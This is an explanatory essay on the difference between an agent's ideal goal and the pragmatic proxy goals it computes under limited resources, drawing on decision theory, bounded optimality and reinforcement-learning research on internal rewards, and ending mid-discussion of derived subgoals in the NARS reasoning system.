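# Ideal goals and pragmatic goals in self-improving agents

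## What are an agent's ideal goal and its pragmatic goals?

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions based on it, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Most agents cannot work out, when they choose, which action best serves their goal. A chess program exists to win games, but on move twelve it has no way to compute which of its thirty or so legal moves leads to a win, so it counts pieces instead. Winning is the program's ideal goal, meaning the objective that ultimately determines whether the agent has succeeded, whether or not the agent can compute it. A favourable piece count is a pragmatic goal, meaning a simpler objective that the agent computes and acts on because the ideal one takes too much computation to evaluate.

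People constantly make the same kind of substitution, usually without harm. It is a harder problem for agents that can rewrite their own programs, including the part that evaluates outcomes, because they might make the substitute permanent.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, supplies most of the vocabulary. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, writes it as u : X → ℝ, where X is the set of outcomes and ℝ the real numbers. Since agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring, the theory has them compare acts by expected utility. *On expected utility, part 1* gives the recipe in words: multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability, then add up the results. In symbols, for an act a with possible outcomes x,

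EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x).

A traveller values catching a flight at 100 and missing it at 0. The train gets her there in time with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 80. A taxi gets her there in time with probability 0.95, but the fare is worth 10 units to her whether or not she catches the flight, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−10) = 85. She should take the taxi. If the fare were worth 20 units to her, the taxi's expected utility would be 75, and she should take the train.

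The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility theory as the orthodox normative theory, an account of how an agent ought to choose. Economists have often used the same mathematics to describe how people do choose, a distinction drawn in the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. In both uses, the theory leaves open what the agent should want. An ideal goal therefore need not be a good one, and even a program for sending spam has an ideal goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a strong version of this point called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

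### Deadlines, and where the terms come from

The traveller's sum has two terms for each option. Real problems have more, and a bounded agent, one whose time, memory, knowledge or computing power limits how well it can choose, soon becomes unable to add them all up. *Deadlines and AI theory*, a post by a user called Dmytry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, starts from this problem. Dmytry argues that an AI acting in the world is a real-time system and therefore faces deadlines. Maximising utility looks feasible on a multiple-choice question, where the agent scores each answer and picks the best. Inventing a new technology is more like a write-in question. If a design has 1,000 variables and each can take 10 values, there are 10^1000 designs to score, while the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms. Uncertainty creates the same problem.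 If 1,000 unknown facts have 10 possible values each and they interact, the agent has 10^1000 cases to weigh for a single design.

The computation an agent needs depends on how hard each case is to judge, as well as on the number of cases. Later in the thread, Dmytry supposes that a faithful comparison between two possible worlds, by human moral standards, might take 10^15 operations, a number invented for illustration. With a fixed amount of computation, an agent can judge a few cases carefully or many cases roughly, by scoring them on something other than its goal. Dmytry concludes that an AI of any size will have to follow its goals less accurately to save time. It will use methods that "have different goals, but are faster computationally" whenever it reasons that doing so raises expected utility, as measured by its ideal goal, under the deadline.

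Dmytry argues that a bigger computer strengthens the case for compromise, and uses sorting as an illustration. The number of steps in bubble sort, a naive method, grows with the square of the list's length, while the number in quicksort grows only a little faster than the length itself. On the post's formulas, which ignore constant factors, a million operations can bubble-sort about 1,000 items or quicksort about 88,000. A trillion operations can bubble-sort a million items or quicksort roughly 41 billion, so quicksort's advantage grows from a factor of 88 to about 41,000. The analogy is imperfect because quicksort returns the same list as bubble sort and so gives up no accuracy. It supports the narrower claim that extra computing power increases the advantage of efficient methods. Where the only efficient method available is approximate, the reason to approximate will not weaken as computers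 become more powerful.

Accuracy does suffer in graphics programming, Dmytry's own trade. Maxwell's equations describe exactly how light behaves, but a renderer that solved them would produce a correct image far too late to be useful. Programmers instead write a renderer that needs less computation and deliver it on time, without being sure how closely it meets the specification.

The name for these substitutes came from a commenter in the same thread, who replied that the idea was familiar and that the term to use was "pragmatic goals" or "pragmatic utility function". Dmytry objected that what replaces the utility calculation is entirely different from a goal. The commenter called the term "the best name I have come across so far for the concept", invited better ones, and added that the resulting system would still be goal-oriented, so it could still be described in terms of goals. Dmytry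 then offered "solution" as the general term, with a programming contest as the example. Entrants had to write code that separated two textures in a black-and-white image, and the organisers ranked the entries by accuracy over tens of thousands of images. Dmytry's entry never computed that accuracy, and by this account Dmytry did not compute it mentally either. Dmytry had read about human vision and coded a method inspired by it. Some automatic tuning of parameters at the end did measure accuracy, but it was not essential.

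Both views are partly right. Many methods that save computation contain no score that could be called a substitute goal, so for them "pragmatic goal" is only an outside observer's description. But when an agent computes a substitute score and chooses by it, as the chess program does, the term is literally accurate, and these cases are the clearest to reason about. The commenter also used "pragmatic utility function" more narrowly, to mean one that an agent adopts temporarily for quick and dirty work. It is better to leave temporariness out of the definition, because the main dispute in the thread is whether a self-modifying agent would keep the substitute temporary.

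Hardly anyone outside a few online discussions uses the terms "ideal goal" and "pragmatic goal". Machine learning researchers write about proxy rewards and surrogate losses, chess programmers about evaluation functions, and managers about performance indicators. "Proxy" is the most general of these words and covers any quantity that someone measures or computes in place of the one that matters. A tourist who uses the queue outside a restaurant to guess whether the food is good is using a proxy. If he then decides to eat wherever the queue is longest, the proxy has become a pragmatic goal because it now guides his actions.

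Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists value functions, objective functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents of utility functions in machine learning. Each can guide optimisation, but they often differ in how closely they represent the ideal goal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the reward function defines success. The value function estimates how much future reward a situation will lead to, so a system that chooses by its value function is already acting on a stand-in for its reward.

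### Instrumental goals and search heuristics

Pragmatic goals are easy to confuse with instrumental goals. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to a further end, and the goal's value depends on how well it serves that end. Bostrom bases much of his argument on the distinction between instrumental and final goals, and holds that agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same instrumental goals.

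A woman wants to stay healthy into old age. She books a flu vaccination because she expects it to help. If her doctor tells her she is allergic to an ingredient, she cancels, because she wanted the vaccination only for her health. She also tries to walk 8,000 steps a day. She cannot calculate how one day's walk will affect her health at eighty, so she watches her step counter instead. One evening, with a sore ankle and 7,400 steps, she limps round the block to reach 8,000. The step target began as a means to health, an instrumental goal like the vaccination. It became a pragmatic goal when she stopped checking whether each walk served her health and went by the step count instead.

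An agent drops an instrumental goal once it sees that the goal no longer serves its end. But it may never see that a pragmatic goal no longer serves its ideal goal, because it would have to compare the two, and it adopted the pragmatic goal to avoid that computation.

A pragmatic goal differs from a search heuristic because it changes the measure the agent applies while it is choosing. A search heuristic is a rule of thumb about where to look. For example, someone who has lost her keys may check her coat pockets first. This saves time, though it is sometimes the wrong place to look, and her measure of success is still whether she has the keys.

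These distinctions are harder to draw in practice than in theory, as the chess program shows. The traditional design gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches by subtracting the opponent's total from its own, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Checkmate overrides this score. Suppose the program looks six moves ahead and captures a queen. If it found a forced checkmate within those six moves that includes the capture, then taking the queen was an instrumental goal, because the program judged the capture by whether it led to a win. If it found no checkmate and took the queen because doing so raised its score by 9, it was pursuing a pragmatic goal. The same code produces the same move in both cases.

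Programmers reasonably call the piece count a "heuristic evaluation", since it is a rule of thumb about which positions tend to be won. A pure search rule can also change the measure of success in effect. Suppose that, to save time, the program discards every line of play in which it falls a queen behind. The rule only trims the search, and a win still counts as a win. But the program will now never find a winning queen sacrifice, and in positions that call for one it will play just like a program designed to put keeping its queen ahead of winning. How we classify the rule matters less here than whether anything in the agent still checks its choices against the ideal goal, and when.

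### Three meanings of "true objective"

An ideal goal is the objective that ultimately determines whether the agent has succeeded. This definition is ambiguous because different parties might judge success. Writers on this subject use "true objective" for at least three things: what the agent's own program defines as success, what the agent's designer wants, and what the process that shaped the agent selected for.

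*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on the same forum, has an example that pulls the first two apart. A robot moves about, fires at whatever is blue in its camera image, and continues on its way. Anyone watching would take it for a machine whose purpose is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Perhaps, though, it is a surgical robot, and the blue is a dye that marks cancer cells. In that case its designer wants dead cancer cells and has no interest in blue. If the dye leaks into healthy tissue, the robot will destroy healthy tissue. By the designer's objective that is a disaster, while by the rule in the program nothing has gone wrong. (Whether a bare rule of this kind amounts to a goal at all is a further matter, and some doubt that agents in general have an ideal goal to be found.)

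The third meaning applies when nobody wrote the rule by hand. If engineers had generated a thousand variants of the robot at random, tried them on slides in which only the cancer cells carried dye, and kept the variants that scored best, the process would have selected for high scores on those slides. A variant that fires at blue and a variant that somehow recognises cancer would have done equally well, so the selection gives no reason to prefer either description of what the survivor is after. Human beings are the standard natural example. Evolution favoured ancestors who left descendants, and produced people who want food, company and sleep, and who seldom choose what to eat by how it affects the number of their descendants. Evolution had no designer, but what it selected for still differs from what people want.

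Which goals count as pragmatic depends on which of these meanings is chosen. Relative to winning, the piece count is a pragmatic goal. But the company that sells the chess program may want customers who enjoy playing and renew their subscriptions. Relative to that aim, winning is also a pragmatic goal, and a poor one if the program crushes every beginner. A claim that an agent has kept or abandoned its true objective is therefore unclear unless the objective is specified. An agent that rewrites itself but preserves its success criterion exactly has kept its objective in the first sense. If the criterion misrepresented what the designer wanted, the agent has preserved that mistake too.

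## Why would an agent pursue anything other than its true objective?

An agent usually pursues something else because pursuing its true objective directly would take too much computation. Dmytry's design problem, for example, has 10^1000 possible solutions, more than any hardware could ever check. A machine that had scored a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^35 by now, and one a trillion times faster would have finished about 4 × 10^47.

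Even storing a goal can take too much memory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot that needs probabilities and utilities for 50 independent propositions. Each combination of true and false is a separate possible world, so there are 2^50 worlds, and the robot has to store more than two quadrillion numbers. If only 20 of the propositions matter to the robot's goal, it needs 2^20 utilities, about a million. If the value of each combination is the sum of separate values for its parts, it needs only 40. Adding separate values is accurate when the parts contribute separately, but sometimes they don't. For example, the owner of a shoe-fetching robot may want a pair and have no use for a single shoe. No sum of separate values can express that, so a robot that relies on one has replaced its ideal goal with a pragmatic one.

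High costs do not by themselves show that an agent should change its goal. It could keep the goal and consider fewer options.

### Keeping the goal and thinking less

The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that look for a good enough option instead of the best one. Such a satisficing agent sets an aspiration level in advance and stops deliberating once it finds an option that meets it. A woman selling her house might accept the first offer above £300,000. She would still prefer more money, but she gives up the search for the best offer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian granted that satisficing helps to describe real people and organisations, but objected that it had produced no general method for designing an agent. For some problems a designer can calculate the best aspiration level, but the calculation treats everything else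 about the agent as fixed.

Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, is more flexible. The agent weighs the expected benefit of further thought against the time and other resources it would use. Suppose a driver reaches a fork and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the left road is faster. The wrong road would take 10 minutes longer, so if she turns left at once, her expected loss is 4 minutes. Studying the map would tell her which road is faster, so she should study it if that takes 3 minutes, but not if it takes 5. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and resources spent on deliberation.

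The driver's sum was easy because I supplied the numbers.

In practice she would have to estimate how long the map will take and how likely it is to help. Making those estimates also takes time, so she could ask whether they are worth making. Each new level of reasoning takes more time, and deciding whether it is worth that time requires a further level. The regress ends only when, at some level, she follows a fixed rule without deliberating about it. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision. Chess programs use simple rules to limit how far they look ahead. These rules work well, but nobody has shown that they are the best available.

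*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the puzzle with an agent that can turn left, turn right, or calculate which turn is better and then take it. Calculating takes time and effort, so the agent would do best to take the better turn immediately, but it does not know which turn that is. According to the textbook, expected utility theory specifies which act to choose but not how to choose it, so an agent can conform to it by habit or rule. An agent can also make decisions easier by changing what it values. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop for soap, and who values carrying out her plans, need not reconsider at every corner. She set out because she wanted soap, but along the way she is guided by whether she is following her plan, which is much easier to check.

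### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program an agent should run, instead of which action or which line of thought it should choose. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in an environment drawn from the set E. A perfectly rational agent would use the best of all possible mappings from observations to actions, including mappings that no machine could compute in time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its own machine can run:

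l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

V does not need a separate term for thinking time, because a program that thinks for too long produces worse results. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament it would lose on time, so its V is low.

A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. This number is finite, so at least one of the programs must have the best expected tournament results. Nobody knows which, and the definition gives no way to find out. A programmer, evolution or a learning process still has to search for it, and V doesn't account for the resources that search takes.

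Bounded optimality also separates the standard used to judge an agent from what the agent computes. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, and say that some designs may represent it explicitly but none has to. A program that counts chess pieces can therefore be bounded-optimal for winning. The definition does not favour programs that calculate the ideal goal over programs that calculate something else.

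They prove their main results for simple agents that choose among ready-made decision rules, each with a known running time and quality. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. That is the 5-second rule if the deadline is 6 seconds, and the 7-second rule if it is 8. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time only 30% of the time and scores 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule scores 0.25. The proofs treat each rule as a black box, so they apply whether the rules compute the real objective or a proxy.

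Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a small change in hardware can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let Vmin(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that

Vmin(l, kM, n) ≥ Vmin(l′, M, n), for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

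where kM is a machine k times as fast as M, or one with k times the memory. In other words, the program needs only a constant factor of extra hardware to match any rival in the worst case, once the environment is complex enough. A second version compares average results instead of worst cases. Many programs might meet either standard while computing quite different internal scores.

### Ten seconds to choose

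A small example shows when using a proxy works better than considering fewer options. An agent has 10 seconds to choose from a very large set of options. It can compute an option's exact value in 1 second or a proxy score in 0.01 second, so it can evaluate 10 options exactly or 1,000 by proxy. Suppose the options' values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the proxy score P has the same distribution, and that an option's value and proxy score are jointly normal with correlation ρ.

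The best of 10 independent draws averages 1.54, so that is what exact evaluation earns. The highest of 1,000 proxy scores averages 3.24, but the agent receives the true value of the option it picks, not the score. Under these assumptions, the true value is

value = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · ε,

where ε is noise with mean 0 that is independent of P. Picking the highest proxy score does nothing to select for ε, so the noise averages out and the agent earns 3.24ρ. The proxy therefore wins when ρ is above 1.54/3.24, or about 0.47. A proxy with that correlation explains less than a quarter of the variation in true value. At a correlation of 0.7 the proxy earns 2.27 on average, and at 0.3 it earns 0.97.

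With more time, the proxy must correlate more closely with the true objective to be worth using. In 100 seconds, the agent can find the best of 100 options exactly, which averages 2.51, or the best proxy score among 10,000, which averages 3.85, so the proxy now needs a correlation above 0.65. This qualifies Dmytry's claim that bigger computers strengthen the case for compromise. The efficient method's advantage kept growing in the sorting comparison, but the proxy's advantage shrinks because each extra option adds less to the expected maximum. If there were only 1,000 options, an agent with 1,000 seconds could evaluate them all exactly, and no proxy could do better.

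The agent can also combine the two methods. If the correlation is 0.5, it could spend 5 seconds scoring 500 options by proxy and the other 5 seconds evaluating the top five exactly. This earns about 2.3 on average, compared with 1.62 for the proxy alone and 1.54 for exact evaluation alone. So even where the proxy does better alone than the ideal goal does alone, the agent may do best to use the ideal goal for a final check.

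The example assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-scoring options as elsewhere, which favors proxies. It also favors exact evaluation, because many agents will never have enough time to evaluate their ideal goal exactly.

### Rewarding an agent for something else

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the same trade-off in agents that learn and act over thousands of steps. The usual practice is to use one reward function both to judge the agent and to guide its behaviour. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated these roles and defined the optimal reward problem:

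r_best = argmax E[F(h)], over all reward functions r that the agent can use.

Here h is the history of an agent guided by r over its lifetime in a randomly chosen environment, and F is the fitness of that history. Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, where F is reproductive success. The set of reward functions includes one that rewards fitness itself, so the best function in the set can never do worse than that one. Whether it does better depends on the agent and its environment.

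Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal on a 6 × 6 grid, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food, but the animal had to open the box and eat on the next step or the food would escape. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. The animal learned through Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and on the state of the boxes. They tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best ones led to more meals than the best function based only on eating.

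In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so it encouraged the animal to open boxes before there was anything to eat. When food appeared, the animal already knew where the boxes were and how to use them. With the best reward function based only on eating, it mostly loitered near one box and waited for it to close. Rewarding open boxes raised fitness only up to a point, because some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often but led the animals to neglect eating.

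Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that a different reward helps because it compensates for an agent's limits. In their framework the designer has an objective reward R_E and the agent has an internal reward R_I. The agent acts to maximise its internal reward over the history h, while the designer judges h by the objective reward, usually averaged per step. All the agent's other settings, such as its planning depth and learning rate, go into a parameter θ. The designer chooses the internal reward and θ together to get the highest expected objective reward. Sorg and colleagues distinguish six types of agent, according to which of these choices are open:

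| | Settings the designer happens to favour | Best settings within the agent's limits | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the objective reward | A: conventional agent | B: θ-optimal agent | C: θ-unbounded agent |
| Agent uses the best internal reward | D: F-optimal agent | E: boundedly optimal agent | F: unbounded agent |

Moving right or down in the table never makes the agent worse, because each move gives the designer more options. The central claim is that in many environments the boundedly optimal agent does strictly better than the θ-optimal agent. Sorg and colleagues could not test this directly because finding the best settings is intractable, so their experiments compare a conventional agent with an approximation to the F-optimal agent, using the same settings for both. Tuning the conventional agent's settings further might have closed part of the gap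 without changing the reward.

### The five experiments

The first experiment limited how far ahead the agent could plan. A simulated bird lived on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three corridors, with a worm at the right-hand end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The bird sometimes had to plan as many as 8 steps ahead to reach a worm. When the worm lay beyond the bird's planning depth, every action looked equally good to the bird, so it moved at random.

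The internal reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action in that place. The bonus encouraged the bird to keep exploring systematically. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on eating and exploring at every planning depth from 0 to 9. The internal reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird did not plan and acted at random whatever its reward, or at depths 8 and 9, where it already acted optimally with the objective reward. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

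In the second experiment, the bird had effectively unlimited planning depth but couldn't see the worm until they were on the same square. It also had no memory of which corridors it had checked. With the objective reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, or about 1,200 in the same number of steps. The bird with the objective reward probably did so badly because it kept returning to where it had once found food, while the new worm was always somewhere else. With the best internal reward, it ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two-thirds of the 0.1153 that an unbounded agent achieved by keeping track of where it had looked. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on exploring.

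In the third experiment, the bird had a faulty model of its world. Two squares in the middle formed a dark room in which the bird could not tell where it was. Guided by the objective reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for situations the model predicted badly and a small bonus for rarely tried actions, so that the bird would learn a model. With the best weights on the penalty and bonus, the bird avoided the room and took the longer route around it.

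The fourth experiment replaced the dark room with a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model could not represent the link between the wind and the worm's position, so a bird with the objective reward kept trying to push through. A bird with the same kind of internal reward as before took the long way round. The experiment also swapped the rewards between the two worlds. In the windy world, a bird with the reward tuned for the dark room got 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 it got with the reward tuned for that world. With a version that had rounded weights, it got 0.0801. So these penalties did more than encode the details of one map, though the two worlds are very similar.

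| Worms eaten per step | Hidden worm | Dark room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-worm world, the reference agent is the unbounded agent. In the other two worlds, it is the best agent that avoids the squares the bird has trouble modelling.

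The final experiment used a standard test problem designed by other researchers. The agent controls a two-part robot arm by applying torque at the elbow, and has to swing the tip above a line in as few steps as possible. It is limited by dividing the continuous range of positions and speeds into coarse bins. The best internal reward that Sorg and colleagues found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. It helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent could not use information about height. At many resolutions, changing the reward improved results more than refining the bins did.

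All five experiments are small, and the researchers chose reward features that they expected to suit each limit. They also tested candidate rewards by simulating the agent in the environment where it would later act, so part of the benefit comes from knowledge of that environment encoded in the internal reward. But the experiments show that an agent can serve its designer's goal far better when it pursues something else, and that the right substitute depends on what the agent is bad at. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives an example from human evolution. Many people remain afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. Humans are poor at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal, so a general fear of snakes may have served our ancestors better than trying to judge each one accurately.

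In these experiments, the agent uses the internal reward throughout its planning, and its behaviour can differ permanently from what the objective reward would produce. The internal reward therefore changes the agent's goal and is more than a search heuristic. It also differs from the kind of reward shaping that speeds up learning while leaving the best behaviour unchanged. Sorg compares internal rewards with the older practice of keeping the objective reward and estimating the value of positions at the end of each line of search. Internal rewards can reproduce anything these estimates achieve, and they did better in several planning methods.

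### What an unbounded agent would gain

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different goal, because it can already maximise the objective reward. The 2010 paper makes this conjecture about agents E and F, but the reason it gives applies to C and F, the two unbounded agents. In the thesis, Sorg restates it for C and F as a claim, not a conjecture.

The claim that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a substitute goal is close to true by definition. The unbounded set contains every possible mapping from histories to actions, including the one that earns the most objective reward, and no change of goal can improve on that mapping. A more useful prediction is that the benefit of a substitute shrinks as an agent approaches this ideal. The planning-depth experiment supports this prediction, but more limited agents do not always benefit more. There was no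 benefit at depth 0, because an agent needs enough ability to make use of the substitute.

The conjecture also assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does, but other agents may respond to what they believe about its program or goal. Russell and Subramanian mention a result from game theory about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When unbounded players play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. If the players are simple machines with few enough internal states, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. A known limit on thinking can therefore benefit an agent, and a known commitment to a different goal might do so for the same reason, even if the agent has unlimited computing power. The experiments with birds and worms do not test this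 possibility.

### From a designer's choice to an agent's own

In all these experiments, a designer chose a reward for an agent. Concluding that an agent should choose a new goal for its own successor requires a further step. The designer could run thousands of simulations without using any of the agent's time, and still had the objective reward to check the results against before trying again. An agent that rewrites itself has to use its own resources for the search, and if it overwrites its old goal, it may have nothing left to check the new one against.

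Bratman, Singh and colleagues tested the first of these differences in *Strong Mitigation* (2012). They call it weak mitigation when a better internal reward exists, and strong mitigation when finding it is worth the computing time. Their agent divides its computing time between a critic, which chooses internal rewards, and an actor, which plans using those rewards. Strong mitigation occurs when the best such agent earns more objective reward than the best conventional agent with the same computing budget.

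In a small foraging world, the divided agent did better than the conventional agent when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the conventional agent did better by spending all of it on planning, and at a planning depth of 11 it acted optimally. In a larger foraging world, with a more efficient planning method and a correct model supplied, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, the divided agent did better at every time limit tested, partly because its rewards encouraged it to explore.

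The result also depends on having a suitable critic. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, a critic that chose different rewards for different situations beat the conventional agent when there were less than about 4 milliseconds for each decision. A critic that looked for a single reward to use everywhere did poorly, because no reward in its set was very useful throughout the task. Even the successful critic did badly when the actor had to learn its model at the same time, perhaps because the actor kept changing.

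Bratman and colleagues also tried the board game Othello, where the objective reward was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The critic learned to reward the actor for holding particular squares. In one configuration this nearly doubled the time per decision compared with a conventional agent at the same search settings. But the learned rewards improved play so much that, within the same time, the divided agent won more often even with less search. This is the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond small grid worlds, although both agents played against a single fixed opponent.

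Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, built an agent that adjusts its own internal reward as it acts. The internal reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how recently the agent visited a place. After each action, the agent estimates how a small change in the weights would have changed its behaviour and thereby affected the objective reward. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises that reward. In a foraging world where food was never more than 6 steps away, adjusting the internal reward didn't help an agent that planned 6 steps ahead, but it greatly improved the performance of agents that planned fewer steps ahead.

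The method also helped agents whose models were wrong. In one test, the model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, but agents at every planning depth eventually reached the best possible performance. Sorg and colleagues prove that a large enough table of rewards can make a planning agent behave in any way, however bad its model. Such a table is in effect a list of what to do in each situation, and calling it the agent's goal seems to add little.

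More recently, Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a method that lets an agent design its own reward while it learns, without an expert's help. The method combines learned rewards with exploration bonuses, and aims to speed up learning in tasks where the agent rarely receives the original reward. The test environments are again small, and some include distractor states that could draw the agent away from its task.

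The systems that Bratman and Sorg built keep the objective reward. Bratman's critic uses it to choose rewards for the actor, and Sorg's agent uses it to adjust the weights. The actor pursues a pragmatic goal, while the agent as a whole still pursues its ideal goal. These results therefore support a self-modifying agent in running part of itself, or a successor, on a substitute goal under its continued supervision, but not in deleting the original goal.

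The objective reward was also easy to obtain. The agent received a signal at every step showing whether it had eaten a worm, and the rules of Othello determined who had won. The agents could always recognise the reward, even when they struggled to plan for it or learn how to get it. An agent whose ideal goal is human welfare over the next century has no such signal, so it could not supervise a substitute in the same way. The ten-second example covers goals that are hard to evaluate, but it assumes that the agent knows how well its proxy correlates with the goal. The agent would have to learn that by evaluating the ideal goal at least some of the time.

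How long an agent will use a substitute also matters. Bratman and colleagues point out that a resource-intensive search for a good reward can still be worthwhile if the agent uses the result for long enough. If the search reduces objective reward by the equivalent of 1,000 units, and the new internal reward earns an extra 0.01 units per step, the agent recovers the loss after 100,000 steps. This favours substitutes that last, but the environment may change before the agent recovers the loss, and the substitute may stop working. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small to settle on one stable design will have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. It therefore needs some way to tell when its current program no longer serves the ideal goal.

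## How do pragmatic goals arise?

The origin of a pragmatic goal partly determines whether an agent can tell that the goal has stopped working. In the experiments with birds and worms, a designer chose the pragmatic goal. An agent can also learn one from experience, or derive one as a step towards something else and keep pursuing it. A training process can select for one without anybody intending it, and an agent can deliberately adopt one for a single job. The ideal goal stays in the system and can correct the pragmatic goal in only some of these cases.

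### Learning an estimate from later estimates

A chess program that learns by playing gets its reward only when the game ends, say 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Until then, it compares moves using a value function V. With this reward, V(s) is the program's estimate of its chance of winning from position s.

The simplest way to learn V is to average results. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, gives a rule for updating an average one result at a time. If A₍k−1₎ is the average of the first k − 1 results and v₍k₎ is the next result, the new average is

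A₍k₎ = A₍k−1₎ + (1/k)(v₍k₎ − A₍k−1₎).

A program that has won two of four games from some position has an average of 0.5. If it wins the fifth, the average rises by a fifth of the difference between 1 and 0.5, to 0.6. For the kth game, the fraction is 1/k. Programmers often replace it with a fixed step size α so that recent games count for more, which helps when the program's play is changing.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, starts from a version of this rule in which the program plays to the end and then moves V towards the reward it actually received. The program learns nothing from a game until the game is over. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the estimate from one step later in place of the final result:

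V(S₍t₎) ← V(S₍t₎) + α[R₍t+1₎ + γV(S₍t+1₎) − V(S₍t₎)].

Here S₍t₎ is the situation at time t, R₍t+1₎ is the reward on the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new estimate and the old one.

Suppose the program gives its current position a value of 0.50. It moves, its opponent replies, and it gives the resulting position a value of 0.70. The game is still going, so the reward is 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the program raises the value of the earlier position to 0.52. If it had waited until the game ended and lost, it would have lowered that value to 0.45.

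The program raised the value to 0.52 based on another of its own estimates. If the true chance of winning from the later position was only 0.40, an accurate estimate would have lowered the earlier value to 0.49, so the update went in the wrong direction. The program receives a real result only when the game ends. When it wins from a position it valued at 0.90, the reward is 1 and no further reward can follow, so it raises that value to 0.91. Over many games, the updates carry information about these results back to earlier positions.

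The program cannot compute which move leads to a win, so it looks up V for each position within reach and plays towards the one with the highest value. The traditional design counts pieces for the same reason.

The programmer chooses to use a value function and decides its form, and the program learns the numbers from experience. The ideal goal remains in the system as the reward, which corrects V as long as learning continues. If the program kept a separate entry for every position, visited each one often enough and reduced α at a suitable rate, V would converge to the true chances of winning given how the program plays. Chess has far too many positions for that, so programs use functions that treat similar positions alike, and errors can persist in positions that rarely occur. If the programmer turns learning off before releasing the program, the reward no longer corrects V, and the program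 keeps choosing moves using the estimates it had at that point.

### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

An agent that reasons about means and ends can produce its own proxies. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang describes how this happens in NARS, a reasoning system he designed to operate with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang calls the goals people give the system "original" and those it produces from them "derivative". NARS derives goal B from goal A when it believes that achieving B will lead, to some extent, to A.

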